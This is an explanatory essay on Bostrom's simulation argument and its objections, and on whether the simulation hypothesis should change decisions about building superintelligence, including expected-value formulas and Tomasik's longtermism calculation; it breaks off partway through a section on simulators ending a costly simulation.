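# Does the simulation hypothesis bear on decisions about advanced technology and the Singularity?

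## The simulation argument and the idea of a singularity

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is a computer simulation run by someone outside it. Writers on the hypothesis call whoever runs it the simulators. They could be descendants of a species like ours, aliens, or AI systems. The simulators' world may itself be a simulation inside another, and the reality beneath them all, which nobody simulates, is called the basement level.

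Most of the discussion goes back to one short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argued that at least one of three things is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage.
2. Hardly any posthuman civilization runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

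A civilization is posthuman in his sense (or "mature", a less loaded word) once it has most of the technology that known physics and the available matter and energy allow. An ancestor simulation is a simulation of a civilization's own past, or of variants of that past, with conscious people in it. The conclusion of the simulation argument is that at least one item on the list is true, while the simulation hypothesis is only the last item.

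The idea of a singularity has a separate history from the simulation argument. A singularity is a rapid rise to superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond that of any human, as each generation of AI builds a more capable one. The two ideas are connected because simulators, if there are any, could presumably stop, permit or shape such an event. Some writers have asked whether people who build advanced AI should take that into account.

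### Counting simulated people

Bostrom starts with computing power. A mature civilization could turn a planet into a computer, and he adopts a rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a machine of about that mass. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and that the mental history of all humankind, counted as 100 billion people living fifty years each, amounts to 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Multiplying those factors gives a total about ten times as large, but this doesn't affect the argument, because one planet-sized machine could still run a million such histories in under half a minute.

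Simulating the surroundings takes little computing power by comparison, because simulators need to compute only enough to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They can leave the inside of the Earth mostly blank, represent distant stars crudely, and add microscopic detail when someone looks through a microscope. If an inhabitant did spot an error, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rewind the simulation a few seconds. For this reason, claims that physics rules out simulating a whole universe do not change Bostrom's view.

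Now the formula. Write $f_P$ for the fraction of civilizations at our technological level that survive to maturity, and $N$ for the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature civilization runs. Suppose that on average $H$ people live in a civilization before it matures. Each ancestor simulation replays $H$ lives, so for every $H$ people outside simulations there are $f_P \times N \times H$ people inside them. $H$ cancels, and the fraction of all people with human-like experiences who live in simulations comes to

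$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \times N}{f_P \times N + 1}$$

If 1% of civilizations reach maturity and each of these runs a million ancestor simulations on average, then $f_P \times N$ is 10,000, and the fraction is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

Bostrom splits $N$ into the share of mature civilizations that are interested in ancestor simulations and the number of simulations an interested civilization runs. If 1% of civilizations still mature, but only one in ten thousand of those is interested and each interested one runs a million simulations, $f_P \times N$ falls to 1 and half of all people still live in simulations. Since an interested civilization could run far more than a million, the fraction of people in simulations stays low only if almost no civilizations mature or almost no mature ones are interested. Bostrom's three alternatives are these two possibilities and a high fraction of people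 in simulations.

Eight years later, *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) pointed out a mistake in this calculation. $H$ cancels only if civilizations that never run simulations have about as many people in them as civilizations that do. For example, a universe might contain two civilizations. One lasts very long without maturing and has a million billion inhabitants in all. The other matures after 100 billion people have lived and then runs a thousand ancestor simulations. The formula puts the fraction of people living in simulations at 0.998, but the actual fraction is about 0.09.

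Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs and think either is enough. The first is to assume that the two kinds of civilization don't differ astronomically in how many people live before maturity. Even a difference of a factor of a million would leave the argument intact. If simulating civilizations have 100 billion people each before they mature, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion to undermine it, which would take about 100 million years at a steady population of 20 billion. The second repair uses what we know about our place in history. If we rank everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first 1 MHz processor, at most one person in any history has rank one billion, however long that history lasts. A huge civilization that never matures therefore adds no extra people in that position.

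Wehr (2017) tried to formalize both patches in predicate logic, reports errors in each, and judges the corrected versions much less impressive than the originals seemed. Still, the population assumption is easy to believe, and the more serious disputes are about other points.

### Whether anyone would be inside

The count matters only if simulated people have experiences. Bostrom assumes that they can, based on substrate independence, the idea that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the right computational processes occur. His argument needs only a weak version, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, say down to individual synapses, would produce experience. It doesn't require every program that behaves like a person to be conscious. He calls the weak version widely accepted and takes it as given.

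Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, doubt that a digital copy of a brain would necessarily be conscious. They cite findings that brains work partly in an analogue way: the size of a neuron's electrical pulse can matter as well as its presence, and neurons affect one another through continuously varying electromagnetic fields. A digital computer can represent a continuous quantity without containing one, much as a simulated thermometer represents expanding mercury although no mercury expands. They then consider two views about consciousness. Panpsychism holds that consciousness, or something it is built from, is a basic property of matter like mass or charge. Panqualityism holds that qualities such as redness are part of the physical world itself. If either is true, a digital copy might reproduce the brain's structure without its experience.

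The remaining scenario is that of the film *The Matrix*, in which real brains are wired up to a simulated world. Summers and Arvan doubt that mature civilizations would put many brains through lives like ours, because those lives are often dull or painful and people prefer fantasy when they choose a virtual world. They also question what would follow if we did live in a simulation. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that most of our ordinary beliefs would still be true, because a simulated table is a real table made of bits. But if we can live in a simulation only as wired-up brains, the other people in it may feel nothing at all, in which case many of our beliefs would be badly wrong.

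They don't claim that either view of consciousness is correct. They concede that their argument might fail if physicists discovered that our world is entirely digital, but add that physicists have made no such discovery and that consciousness might be analogue even then.

A similar doubt arises without the metaphysics. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) bets that experience depends on physical details of the brain, such as exact timing and large-scale electrical oscillations, and that a computer writing values to memory addresses has no process of that kind. If so, simulated minds need something close to biology, which takes too many resources to produce them in large numbers. He also questions the motive for simulating us, since research would seldom need a complete world and recreating our history for entertainment would be rather sadistic. Bostrom's argument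 can accommodate the point about motive, because one of the possibilities it allows is that mature civilizations don't run ancestor simulations. The point about brains is harder to accommodate because it challenges the argument's initial assumption that software can have experiences, and nobody should be more confident that they are software than they are in that assumption.

### From a fraction to a belief about oneself

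If we knew that 99.99% of people with human-like experiences live in simulations, Bostrom says, you should be 99.99% sure that you do too. He bases this on what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction *x* of such people live in simulations, and nothing you know makes your own experiences more or less likely than theirs to be simulated, then your credence (degree of belief) that you live in a simulation should be *x*.

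His analogy is a stretch of junk DNA that 60% of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. If you haven't been tested, you should be 60% sure that you carry it, even though your life differs from everyone else's in many ways. He adds that if everyone bets on being in the simulated majority, almost everyone wins. The same point answers the common reaction that perhaps we are the original civilization and the simulations haven't happened yet. We could be, but if everyone in every simulation reasons like that, nearly all of them are mistaken.

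Brian Weatherson accepts nearly everything up to this step, including that conscious simulated people ("Sims") will probably come to vastly outnumber humans. In *Are You a Sim?*, he rejects the indifference. His argument uses an experience that you are sure only you have had, such as stubbing your toe in a particular way on a particular evening while listening to a particular bootleg recording. A "suman" is either a human who has had that experience or a Sim who hasn't. Almost nobody has had it, so the share of sumans in the population is almost exactly the share of Sims, say above 90%. You don't know whether you are a Sim, so you don't know whether you are a suman either. Indifference would then make you very confident that you are both. But a Sim who is also a suman hasn't had the experience, so you would have to conclude that you probably never stubbed your toe that way, even though you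 know you did.

Weatherson argues that no purely formal rule separates silly, gerrymandered categories such as "suman" from sensible ones. This is his reply to the proposal that indifference should apply only to sensible categories. He thinks the principle is most plausible as a rule for assigning probabilities before any evidence comes in. On that reading, Bostrom also needs to claim that everything you have learned since is equally likely whether or not you live in a simulation.

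Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, responded to the points about odd predicates and about externalism, the view that what you know can depend on facts outside your head. According to Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Bostrom agreed that indifference is reasonable only as a starting point. So the disagreement depends on what counts as evidence. A Sim could share all your evidence if it consists of how things seem to you, but not if it includes the fact that light is striking your eyes, because a Sim has no eyes. Philosophers disagree about this for reasons unrelated to simulations. Weatherson concludes only that a person who stays confident of being human, while knowing that most human-like beings are Sims, has broken no rule of rationality, not that everyone must be so confident.

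### Whether the argument saws off its own branch

Everything we know about computers comes from observing this world. If this world is a simulation, those observations may be no guide to the computers outside it, and then the argument seems to undermine the evidence it relies on.

*The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) answers by considering both possibilities. If we don't live in a simulation, our physics is accurate, mature civilizations could run vast numbers of simulations, and the argument still holds. If we do, the third alternative is already true. In both cases, at least one of the three alternatives is true.

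That reasoning is valid, but Birch shows its limits. He reads the third alternative as the claim that nearly all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. This doesn't follow from our living in one, because the outside world might have much tighter limits on computing than our physics suggests. If simulating a single person took a computer the size of a galaxy, simulated people could be very rare. Splitting the cases therefore yields a fourth option, that we live in a simulation, whatever fraction of people like us do, and no particular credence follows from the four options.

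Birch returns to the DNA analogy to show why. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, and you also learn that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. You shouldn't conclude that you are at least 60% likely to carry it. You can trust the figure only if you have reason to think you're a non-carrier, and that reason would be evidence about your own case, so indifference would no longer apply. Likewise, our estimates of computing power are trustworthy only if we aren't simulated.

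The original argument requires what Birch calls selective scepticism, in which we have good evidence about the ultimate limits of computation but no good evidence that we have two real hands. He considers a few ways to defend this combination. One is that simulated computers may at least set a lower limit on what real ones can do, since a machine can't simulate something more powerful than itself. But simulators could create the appearance of powerful computers without building virtual ones, simply by giving someone the experience of reading about them.

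Birch thinks selective scepticism might be reasonable in one kind of case. If you knew that someone in the basement level had exactly your experiences, and that their science was sound, you could trust the science without knowing whether you were that person. But we know nothing like that about ourselves.

This is the strongest objection to deriving a definite credence in the simulation hypothesis from forecasts about computers, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is improbable. Someone who thinks that simulators would mostly build worlds with physics roughly like their own can keep much of the original reasoning, but they are then relying on an assumption about simulators that the forecasts can't justify.

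### Accepting the argument and doubting the hypothesis

Someone who finds every objection to the simulation argument weak can still think it unlikely that we live in a simulation. The argument also allows that civilizations like ours nearly always destroy themselves, or that mature ones lose interest in ancestor simulations or ban them effectively. Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, notes that strictly speaking the simulation argument isn't an argument for the simulation hypothesis, though it suggests one.

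Bostrom's estimates of the probability that we live in a simulation have stayed vague. In a draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) thought it reasonable to assign roughly equal probability to the three alternatives, which would give the simulation hypothesis about a third. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, later accepted by the philosophy journal *Analysis*, attributes to him a figure on the order of 20%, from 2005. He now says only that the probability is "substantial" and prefers not to give a number because it would seem too precise. He has noticed that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which alternative is true, but disagree about which one it is. Chalmers goes as high as about 25%, according to Godfrey-Smith, who doesn't take the possibility seriously himself.

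These figures are judgements about extinction, consciousness and the motives of unknown civilizations, not results of the formula. Anyone who changes their mind about one of these subjects should expect their figure to shift a lot.

### What a singularity would be

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic reasoning behind the idea of a singularity in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also be better than us at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

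Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's passage into an argument with premises. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will soon follow AI, and that AI++ will soon follow AI+. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His examples include a nuclear war and a decision to prevent the research. Simulators who intervened to stop this process would also count as a defeater.

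One of the more extreme meanings of "singularity" is a speed explosion. If AI systems double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this well short of infinity. Chalmers uses the word only for Good's mechanism, with or without the speed-up.

The argument for a singularity is stronger than the simulation argument in one respect, because it does not depend on whether machines feel anything. Chalmers uses "intelligence" to mean intelligent behaviour. Someone who agrees with Summers and Arvan that digital minds may have no experiences can therefore drop the simulation argument and still expect superintelligence.

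Two of the forecasts that Chalmers collected are already past their dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2030. As of October 2026, those two forecasts have at most a little over four years left. Chalmers himself said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He wrote that before large language models existed, so it is weak evidence about what to expect now. The date matters much more for decisions about AI than for the simulation argument. Bostrom says that the argument works just as well if technological maturity is hundreds of thousands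 of years away.

### The decisions at issue

Bostrom thinks the simulation hypothesis changes very little in ordinary life. To a first approximation, he says, people should do what they would do anyway, such as brushing their teeth and being kind to other people and animals. He makes an exception for machine superintelligence. He finds it plausible that simulation-related considerations matter both to what a superintelligence would choose to do and to how people should create one.

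People have to decide whether to build superintelligence at all, how fast to go, and what form to give it, including what it should want and how it should regard any simulators. If a simulator disliked all superintelligence, that would bear on whether to build it, whereas a dislike of only certain kinds would bear on the form.

Another decision is whether to run ancestor simulations of our own once that becomes possible, and this decision would affect the simulation argument itself. If we ran them, we would have strong evidence that civilizations like ours survive long enough to run such simulations and are interested in doing so. Bostrom argued in his 2001 draft that we would then have to conclude that we live in a simulation ourselves.

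The last decision is whether to run experiments meant to show that our world is simulated. Bostrom doubts that anyone could design a good one and thinks that, if someone did, we should probably not run it.

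## When a hypothesis about our world changes a decision

A hypothesis is relevant to a decision if taking it into account changes which option is best. Many hypotheses don't do this, even when they are surprising and probable. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that we live in a simulation, for example, often has no reason to act differently because of it.

To check whether one does, take two options, such as building superintelligence and not building it, and list the worlds you might be in. For each world, estimate how much better building would turn out than not building (a negative number if it would turn out worse). Multiply each difference by the probability of that world and add up the results:

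$$\Delta = \sum_i P(w_i)\,\big[V(\text{build}, w_i) - V(\text{not build}, w_i)\big]$$

Here $P(w_i)$ is the probability of world $w_i$, and $V$ is the value of an option in that world. If $\Delta$ is positive, building is the better choice. The simulation hypothesis matters to this decision only if counting the simulated worlds changes the sign of $\Delta$, not just its size.

The test assumes that the best option has the highest expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Some people reject that rule when a tiny chance of an enormous gain determines the choice, and arguments about simulations and the far future easily produce such cases.

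### Probability and stakes

It helps to sort the worlds into two groups. Let $p$ be your credence that you live in a simulation, $d_B$ the difference between the options at the basement level, and $d_S$ the average difference across the simulations you might be in. Then

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,d_B + p\,d_S$$

The simulated worlds can reverse the choice only if $d_S$ and $d_B$ have opposite signs and $d_S$ is more than $(1-p)/p$ times as large as $d_B$. At a credence of 99%, $d_S$ needs to be only about a hundredth as large as $d_B$. However high $p$ is, though, $d_S$ must still favour the other option, and for most everyday choices it doesn't. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, argues that we are much more likely to be living in a simulation than at the basement level. Someone he convinces has no reason to stop brushing their teeth, because toothache hurts as much in a simulation as anywhere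 else.

At a credence of 1%, the difference between the options in simulations must be more than 99 times as large as the difference at the basement level, which is demanding but not impossible. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2017) considers a person who is about 99% confident that the world is roughly as it seems and divides the remaining 1% among all radically sceptical scenarios, including simulation. He argues that this 1% "need not be behaviorally inert". Under the formula, it can change a decision if the stakes in the sceptical scenario are very high or if the two options are nearly equal on ordinary grounds.

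Brian Tomasik gives an example in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). Monitoring wild animals helps people reduce the animals' suffering. But if we live in a simulation, watching the animals closely might force the simulators to compute them in more detail, which would create more suffering. Tomasik supposes a 50% chance that the simulators already compute wild animals in full, a 45% chance that they wouldn't do so however closely we looked, and a 5% chance that they would do so only if we monitored the animals. If monitoring lets people cut the suffering on a patch of land by a tenth, the expected benefit is 50% of 10%, or 5% of the normal amount of suffering there. The expected harm is 5% of the remaining 90%, or 4.5%, which nearly cancels the benefit. Tomasik made these numbers up and has no idea whether they are reasonable,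 but they show how a small probability can matter when its effect is large.

### Simulators who punish and simulators who reward

The same method works for superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1/3 chance that we live in a simulation, and that at the basement level building superintelligence is worth 10 more than not building it. Suppose also that in a simulation, building it is worth 30 less than not building it if the simulators punish civilizations that do so, 30 more if they reward them, and the same if they do neither.

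The basement level contributes 2/3 × 10, or about 6.7, to the sum. Write $q$ for the share of simulations whose simulators punish building and $r$ for the share whose simulators reward it. The simulations contribute 1/3 × 30 × $(r - q)$, so the total is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{20}{3} + 10\,(r - q)$$

This is negative only if $q - r$ is greater than 2/3. If every simulator either punishes or rewards, not building is the better choice only when more than five sixths of simulations are of the punishing kind. If half of all simulators do neither, building remains the better choice, because $q - r$ can be at most 1/2.

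An argument against building therefore has to show more than that punishment is somewhat more likely than reward. If 60% of simulations are punishing and 40% are rewarding, $\Delta$ is still about 4.7, which clearly favors building.

The threshold depends heavily on the credence. Someone who is 90% sure of living in a simulation should refrain from building if the punishing share is larger by more than about 4 percentage points. As the credence falls, this condition soon becomes impossible to meet. A comment under the forum post *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* gives 5% as the median answer in a 2011 survey. At 5%, even if every simulator punished building, the penalty would have to exceed 190, rather than 30, to outweigh the gain at the basement level.

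If simulators who would punish us for building an advanced technology are as common as those who would reward us, and the punishments are as large as the rewards, the two cancel out. The decision then depends only on what building it would do in an unsimulated world, even for someone who is 99% sure of living in a simulation. Anyone who wants the simulation hypothesis to count against building therefore needs a reason to expect more punishment than reward, and some critics doubt that we could ever have one.

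### Why Bostrom would change little

Bostrom thinks that, to a first approximation, we should do what we would do anyway. His reasons fit the formula quite well, although he doesn't put them that way. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2001 that people who might be simulated should, among other things, live more for today. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound, but are weak and partly balanced or outweighed by others. This amounts to saying that $d_S$ rarely differs much from what it would be without simulators. He adds that the hypothesis may be false, which further reduces the weight of its implications. He allows that it may have many weak or subtle implications, and denies only that it has any very radical ones at present. His own experience seems consistent with this. He says the simulation argument has clearly influenced his intellectual work, but any effect on his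 personal life has been more subtle, mostly a deeper "existential humility".

Such considerations can conflict, as they do over kindness. Bostrom says simulators might conceivably reward people for their behavior, perhaps by familiar moral standards, which would be an extra reason to be kind. But he also describes partial simulations, in which the simulators simulate a few prominent people in full and everyone else too crudely to produce experience. Being kind to most people in such a simulation would benefit no one.

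Tomasik asks whether that possibility should make us more selfish. With the resources needed to simulate everyone on Earth, simulators could instead run roughly seven billion simulations containing only you. But he thinks simulators who make huge numbers of copies of you in particular must be rare, and those who simulate a wide range of people are probably much more common. It may also be hard to fake your friends and relatives convincingly without simulating them, and they have friends and relatives of their own. His answer is "maybe slightly", which is about what one would expect from Bostrom's first approximation.

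Bostrom's rule is a judgement about how the considerations balance, and he doesn't derive it from more basic principles. It is most convincing when an option's benefits come soon and go to people nearby, because those benefits are much the same in unsimulated reality as in any simulation that includes those people. It is less convincing when most of an option's value lies in the distant future, because a simulation may not run that long.

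### The size of the future

Many people who try to do as much good as possible think that the distant future matters most, a view called longtermism. They usually argue that an enormous number of people could live if humanity survives and settles space (Tomasik mentions an estimate of about $10^{52}$), so even slightly improving the odds or quality of that future does more good than almost anything we can do for people alive now.

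In that argument, we live at the basement level, near the beginning of a very long history. If we live in a simulation, the history ahead of us is probably much shorter, because simulating a civilization that has spread across space would take an enormous amount of computing power. A simulated planet-sized computer, for example, would probably need at least a planet-sized computer to run it. Our choices in a simulation would therefore mostly affect the people and animals around us now, unless those choices also affected the world outside.

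One conclusion is that we should act as if we weren't simulated. Suppose you are 99.9% sure you live in a simulation and have two options. The first is better by $10^{20}$ if you are at the basement level, and the second is better by 1 if you are in a simulation. $\Delta$ is then about $10^{17}$ in favour of the first, and being surer of the simulation hypothesis would hardly change that. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar making the same point. If you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because a great deal depends on what you do if you are right.

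This advice often agrees with Bostrom's, but for different reasons. Bostrom thinks the simulation hypothesis has weak and partly offsetting implications. The argument from stakes would apply even if those implications were strong, provided they mattered little compared with the future of a civilization at the basement level. Someone who accepts this argument can believe they almost certainly live in a simulation and still ignore that possibility in nearly every important decision.

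Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on problems for longtermism, points out that simulation arguments also have implications if we aren't simulated. If we accept such an argument and live at the basement level, we should expect simulated people like us to be rare compared with unsimulated ones. One obvious reason they might be rare is that civilizations like ours fail before they can run simulations. So even at the basement level, the enormous future on which the argument from stakes relies may be less likely than it seemed before we considered simulations. It could still come about if mature civilizations survive but have no interest in simulating people like us.

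Carlsmith also considers the possibility that we live in a simulation with a long future. If that future included many simulations of its own, the same reasoning would apply, and we would probably be in one of those. So he still thinks it very unlikely that we can affect a large future full of simulated people.

### Tomasik's calculation

Tomasik draws a different conclusion from the gap in stakes. He accepts that the far future may matter more than the present, but thinks the simulation argument greatly reduces how much more it matters. He argues against what he calls "far-future fanaticism", the view that the short-term effects of our actions are negligible except for their influence on the far future.

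He compares work aimed at the next few decades with work aimed at the far future, using two examples about wild animals. Replacing lawns with gravel would soon reduce the number of insects that live and suffer there, while spreading the idea that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems might prevent far more suffering much later.

To compare them he measures experience in "sent-years", where one sent-year is the amount of experience in a year of a typical human life and simpler creatures count for less. The calculation uses five quantities:

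- $E$ is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term, meaning the next century or two.
- $N$ is the average amount of experience in the computations that a civilization will run if it is now about to colonize space.
- $F$ is the fraction of $N$ that goes into simulating whole planets at our stage, with most of their people and animals included.
- $T$ is how much more it matters to influence a unit of experience in the far future, where feelings may be more intense and easier to control.
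- $D$ is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future at all.

For every $E$ sent-years on a real planet at our stage there are $N \times F$ on simulated ones. The chance of being on the real planet is therefore $E/(E + NF)$. Work aimed at the far future pays off only there, and its value is then proportional to $N \times T \times D$. Short-term work helps in both cases, as long as the simulation lasts a few decades and includes the creatures concerned, and its value is proportional to $E$. If $L$ stands for the expected value of long-term work and $S$ for that of short-term work, then

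$$\frac{L}{S} = \frac{E}{E + NF}\times\frac{N\,T\,D}{E} = \frac{T\,D}{E/N + F}$$

Under this formula, beyond a certain point, a larger future barely raises the value of long-term work relative to short-term work. Suppose, for simplicity, that $T$ and $D$ are 1 and that simulations of planets like ours take up 1% of future computing. If the future holds a thousand times as much experience as the near term, there are ten simulated Earths for each real one, and long-term work is 91 times as valuable as short-term work. If the future is a thousand times larger still, there are ten thousand simulated Earths for each real one, so the chance that we are on a real one and can affect that future falls almost a thousandfold. The ratio therefore rises only to just under 100, and it stays below 100 however large the future is.

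The argument for acting as if we are unsimulated treated the chance that we are at the basement level as independent of the size of the future there. Tomasik's calculation links the two, because the computers that would make that future so large could also run the simulations we might be in.

In his own estimate, he sets $T$ at 10,000, assuming that 0.01% of future experience might be a hundred million times as intense as ours. He sets $D$ at one in a thousand, combining a factor of ten for uncertainty with a factor of a hundred for the possibility that later generations, or an AI with different values, will undo what we achieve. The factor of ten reflects that one might be 75% confident that a short-term project will help rather than harm, but only about 53% confident about a long-term one. He sets $F$ at one in a million, supposing that about 0.01% of future experience will occur in ancestor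 simulations and that 1% of those will cover the period just before a civilization spreads into space.

With these figures, long-term work is about ten million times as valuable as short-term work. Without simulations, it would be at least $10^{31}$ times as valuable, because he thinks everyone agrees that $E/N$ is tiny, perhaps below $10^{-30}$. The simulation argument therefore reduces the far future's advantage by a factor of about $10^{24}$.

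On Tomasik's figures, the simulation hypothesis isn't relevant to this decision, because long-term work is the better choice whether or not the calculation includes simulations. The hypothesis would change the choice for someone much more pessimistic about influencing the far future. With the other figures fixed, long-term work is better in a world without simulations if $D$ is above about $10^{-34}$, but once simulations are included, $D$ must be above $10^{-10}$. Between these two values, the better choice depends on whether simulators exist.

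Tomasik thinks a better analysis would probably still favour focusing on the far future, and that someone who simply maximizes expected value might favour mostly long-term work. But he prefers a mixture of short-term and long-term work that includes research on the question, because his inputs are so uncertain that other reasonable ones could favour short-term work instead.

### What the calculation depends on

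One objection is that hardly any simulations of planets like ours may ever run. If $F$ is zero, the far future dominates as much as before. Tomasik replies that $F$ could be close to 100% or below $10^{-15}$, and that his argument needs only a modest probability, even 0.01%, that $F$ is well above $E/N$.

That reply depends on whether you think of yourself as one person or as all your copies. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that nobody ever simulates planets like ours, and you regard yourself as one person who is either simulated or not. Then there is at least a 1% chance that you are not simulated and have the whole future ahead of you. On Tomasik's other figures, that makes long-term work about $10^{29}$ times as valuable as short-term work, and the argument for acting like Napoleon applies again. He concedes that this defence might work for someone who thinks of themselves as a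 single copy. But he answers that your decision determines what all your copies do, so a good deed here is repeated in every simulation where a copy of you faces the same situation. If simulations are common, his figures imply about $10^{24}$ simulated Earths for each real one, and short-term help on that many Earths is no longer negligible.

Tomasik shows that, for fixed values of the inputs, the ratio is the same whether you count yourself as one random person or as all your copies. But the choice between these views makes an enormous difference once you are unsure whether simulations are common, as everyone should be. So the claim that the simulation argument reduces the importance of the far future depends on a disputed view about choices that many copies make together. Without that view, the case for acting as if you are not in a simulation is much stronger.

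The calculation also assumes that most simulations are short. Tomasik argues that the computing needed for one long simulation could run many short ones, and that most computer processes and companies also tend to be short-lived. The decades before a civilization spreads into space may also be especially interesting to study, because so much depends on them. These reasons are plausible, but they rest on guesses about simulators' computing resources and interests. If simulators let most of their worlds run for a very long time, the period we live in would take up a tiny part of their computing, and $F$ would be tiny too.

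We might also have a large effect from inside a short simulation if the simulators learned something important from us. Tomasik thinks this is a weak reply. Simulators who wanted new knowledge would do better to ask an AI than to run a world of primates, only a few of whom do research. What they learned from one simulation among very many would also matter little. It isn't clear which of our actions would help them, or whether we should want to.

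Doubts about whether digital minds have experiences weaken the case for short-term help less than one might expect. If simulated people have no experiences, short-term help does no good in a simulation. But most minds in the imagined far future would also be digital, so that future would lose much of its value too. Similarly, if nearly all civilizations die out early, there would be few simulations, but probably also no enormous future for us to influence.

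A more basic objection concerns $D$. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we can't be justified in believing that anything we do now will have a non-negligible positive influence on the world more than a billion years from now. One of his arguments is that any action has some chance of producing infinitely many unpredictable good and bad effects, which would swamp every finite effect in the calculation. If he is right, long-term work on that scale loses its advantage whether or not we live in a simulation, so the simulation hypothesis is again irrelevant to the comparison.

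Carlsmith leaves open whether simulation arguments defeat longtermism or merely lower the expected value of acting on it. He thinks the answer depends on several of the matters above, on how good the opportunities to help in the near term are, and on how willing one is to stake everything on a very small chance of a very large effect. He recommends thinking such arguments through but being slow to act on them when a lot is at stake, especially where they conflict with common sense and seem clever rather than convincing. He also sees a drawback to waiting, because if we live in a short simulation, there may be no wiser descendants to answer the hard questions we would naturally leave to them.

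The simulation hypothesis can affect how fast we should build superintelligence. Suppose that a ten-year delay would make a good long-term future slightly more likely, but would deprive people now alive of medical advances. If we are not in a simulation, the delay could easily be worth it. If we are in a simulation that will stop after several more decades, there is no long-term future to improve and the main effect of delay is the loss of those medical advances, so the simulation hypothesis favours speed. But if building quickly might also kill people now alive, delay would protect them in a simulation too. We therefore have to estimate the near-term risks before we can tell whether the simulation hypothesis should change our decision about the delay.

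## Whether simulators would stop a civilization from reaching superintelligence

The case for building superintelligence quickly if we live in a short simulation assumes that the simulation will end at the same time whatever we do. If the simulators would end it because we built superintelligence, building quickly would only bring the end closer.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Among the sudden ones, he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of our simulation third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He ordered the list roughly by probability, but meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. He added that either our own actions or outside factors could prompt a shutdown. Only the first possibility matters for decisions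 about AI, because nothing we build or refrain from building would affect a shutdown with an outside cause, such as a fire in the simulators' building.

Writers have suggested two reasons why simulators might stop a civilization like ours before it reaches superintelligence. The civilization might require too much computing power to keep simulating, or it might become dangerous to the simulators.

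### The argument from cost

Bostrom raised the possibility of termination for cost in a brief aside in his 2003 paper. Simulating even a single mature civilization might be prohibitively expensive. If it is, he wrote, we should expect our simulators to end the simulation when we are about to become posthuman. Turned into an argument for restraint, the idea looks like this:

1. We live in a simulation, and our simulators have limited computing power.
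2. A civilization that reaches superintelligence takes far more computation to simulate than one that doesn't.
3. Simulators would deal with the extra cost by ending the simulation.
4. Termination would be so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs the benefits of superintelligence.
5. Therefore, we should not build superintelligence.

If we live in a simulation, the simulators plausibly have some limit on their computing power, but the argument requires that limit to be low enough for our activities to matter to them. Our own physics is poor evidence about how low it is. Birch objected to the simulation argument that observations made inside a simulation may tell us little about computers outside it, and Bostrom acknowledges that physics at the basement level might permit vastly more powerful computers than ours does.

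*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* uses the same ignorance to argue for caution. If we found a way to run simulations with few resources, we still couldn't be sure that we were safe, because the discovery would concern the resources we seem to have, which may differ from what our simulators have set aside for us. That seems right, but by the same reasoning, finding that simulations need enormous resources by our standards wouldn't show that they need a lot by our simulators' standards.

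### What a superintelligence would add to the bill

Simulating our current computers probably takes very little of the simulators' computing power. Bostrom thinks a simulation may have to represent computers continuously, down to their individual logic elements, because we build them to exploit microscopic processes and then check the results. But he calls our current computing power negligible by a mature civilization's standards. He adds in a footnote that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains.

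Bostrom estimates that simulating a human brain takes $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, so simulating eight billion brains would take about $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$. Once the combined speed of our computers exceeded that, simulating them would take more computation than simulating our brains. He estimates that a planet-sized computer could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. Faithfully simulating one second of its work would take as much computation as simulating at least a million human histories.

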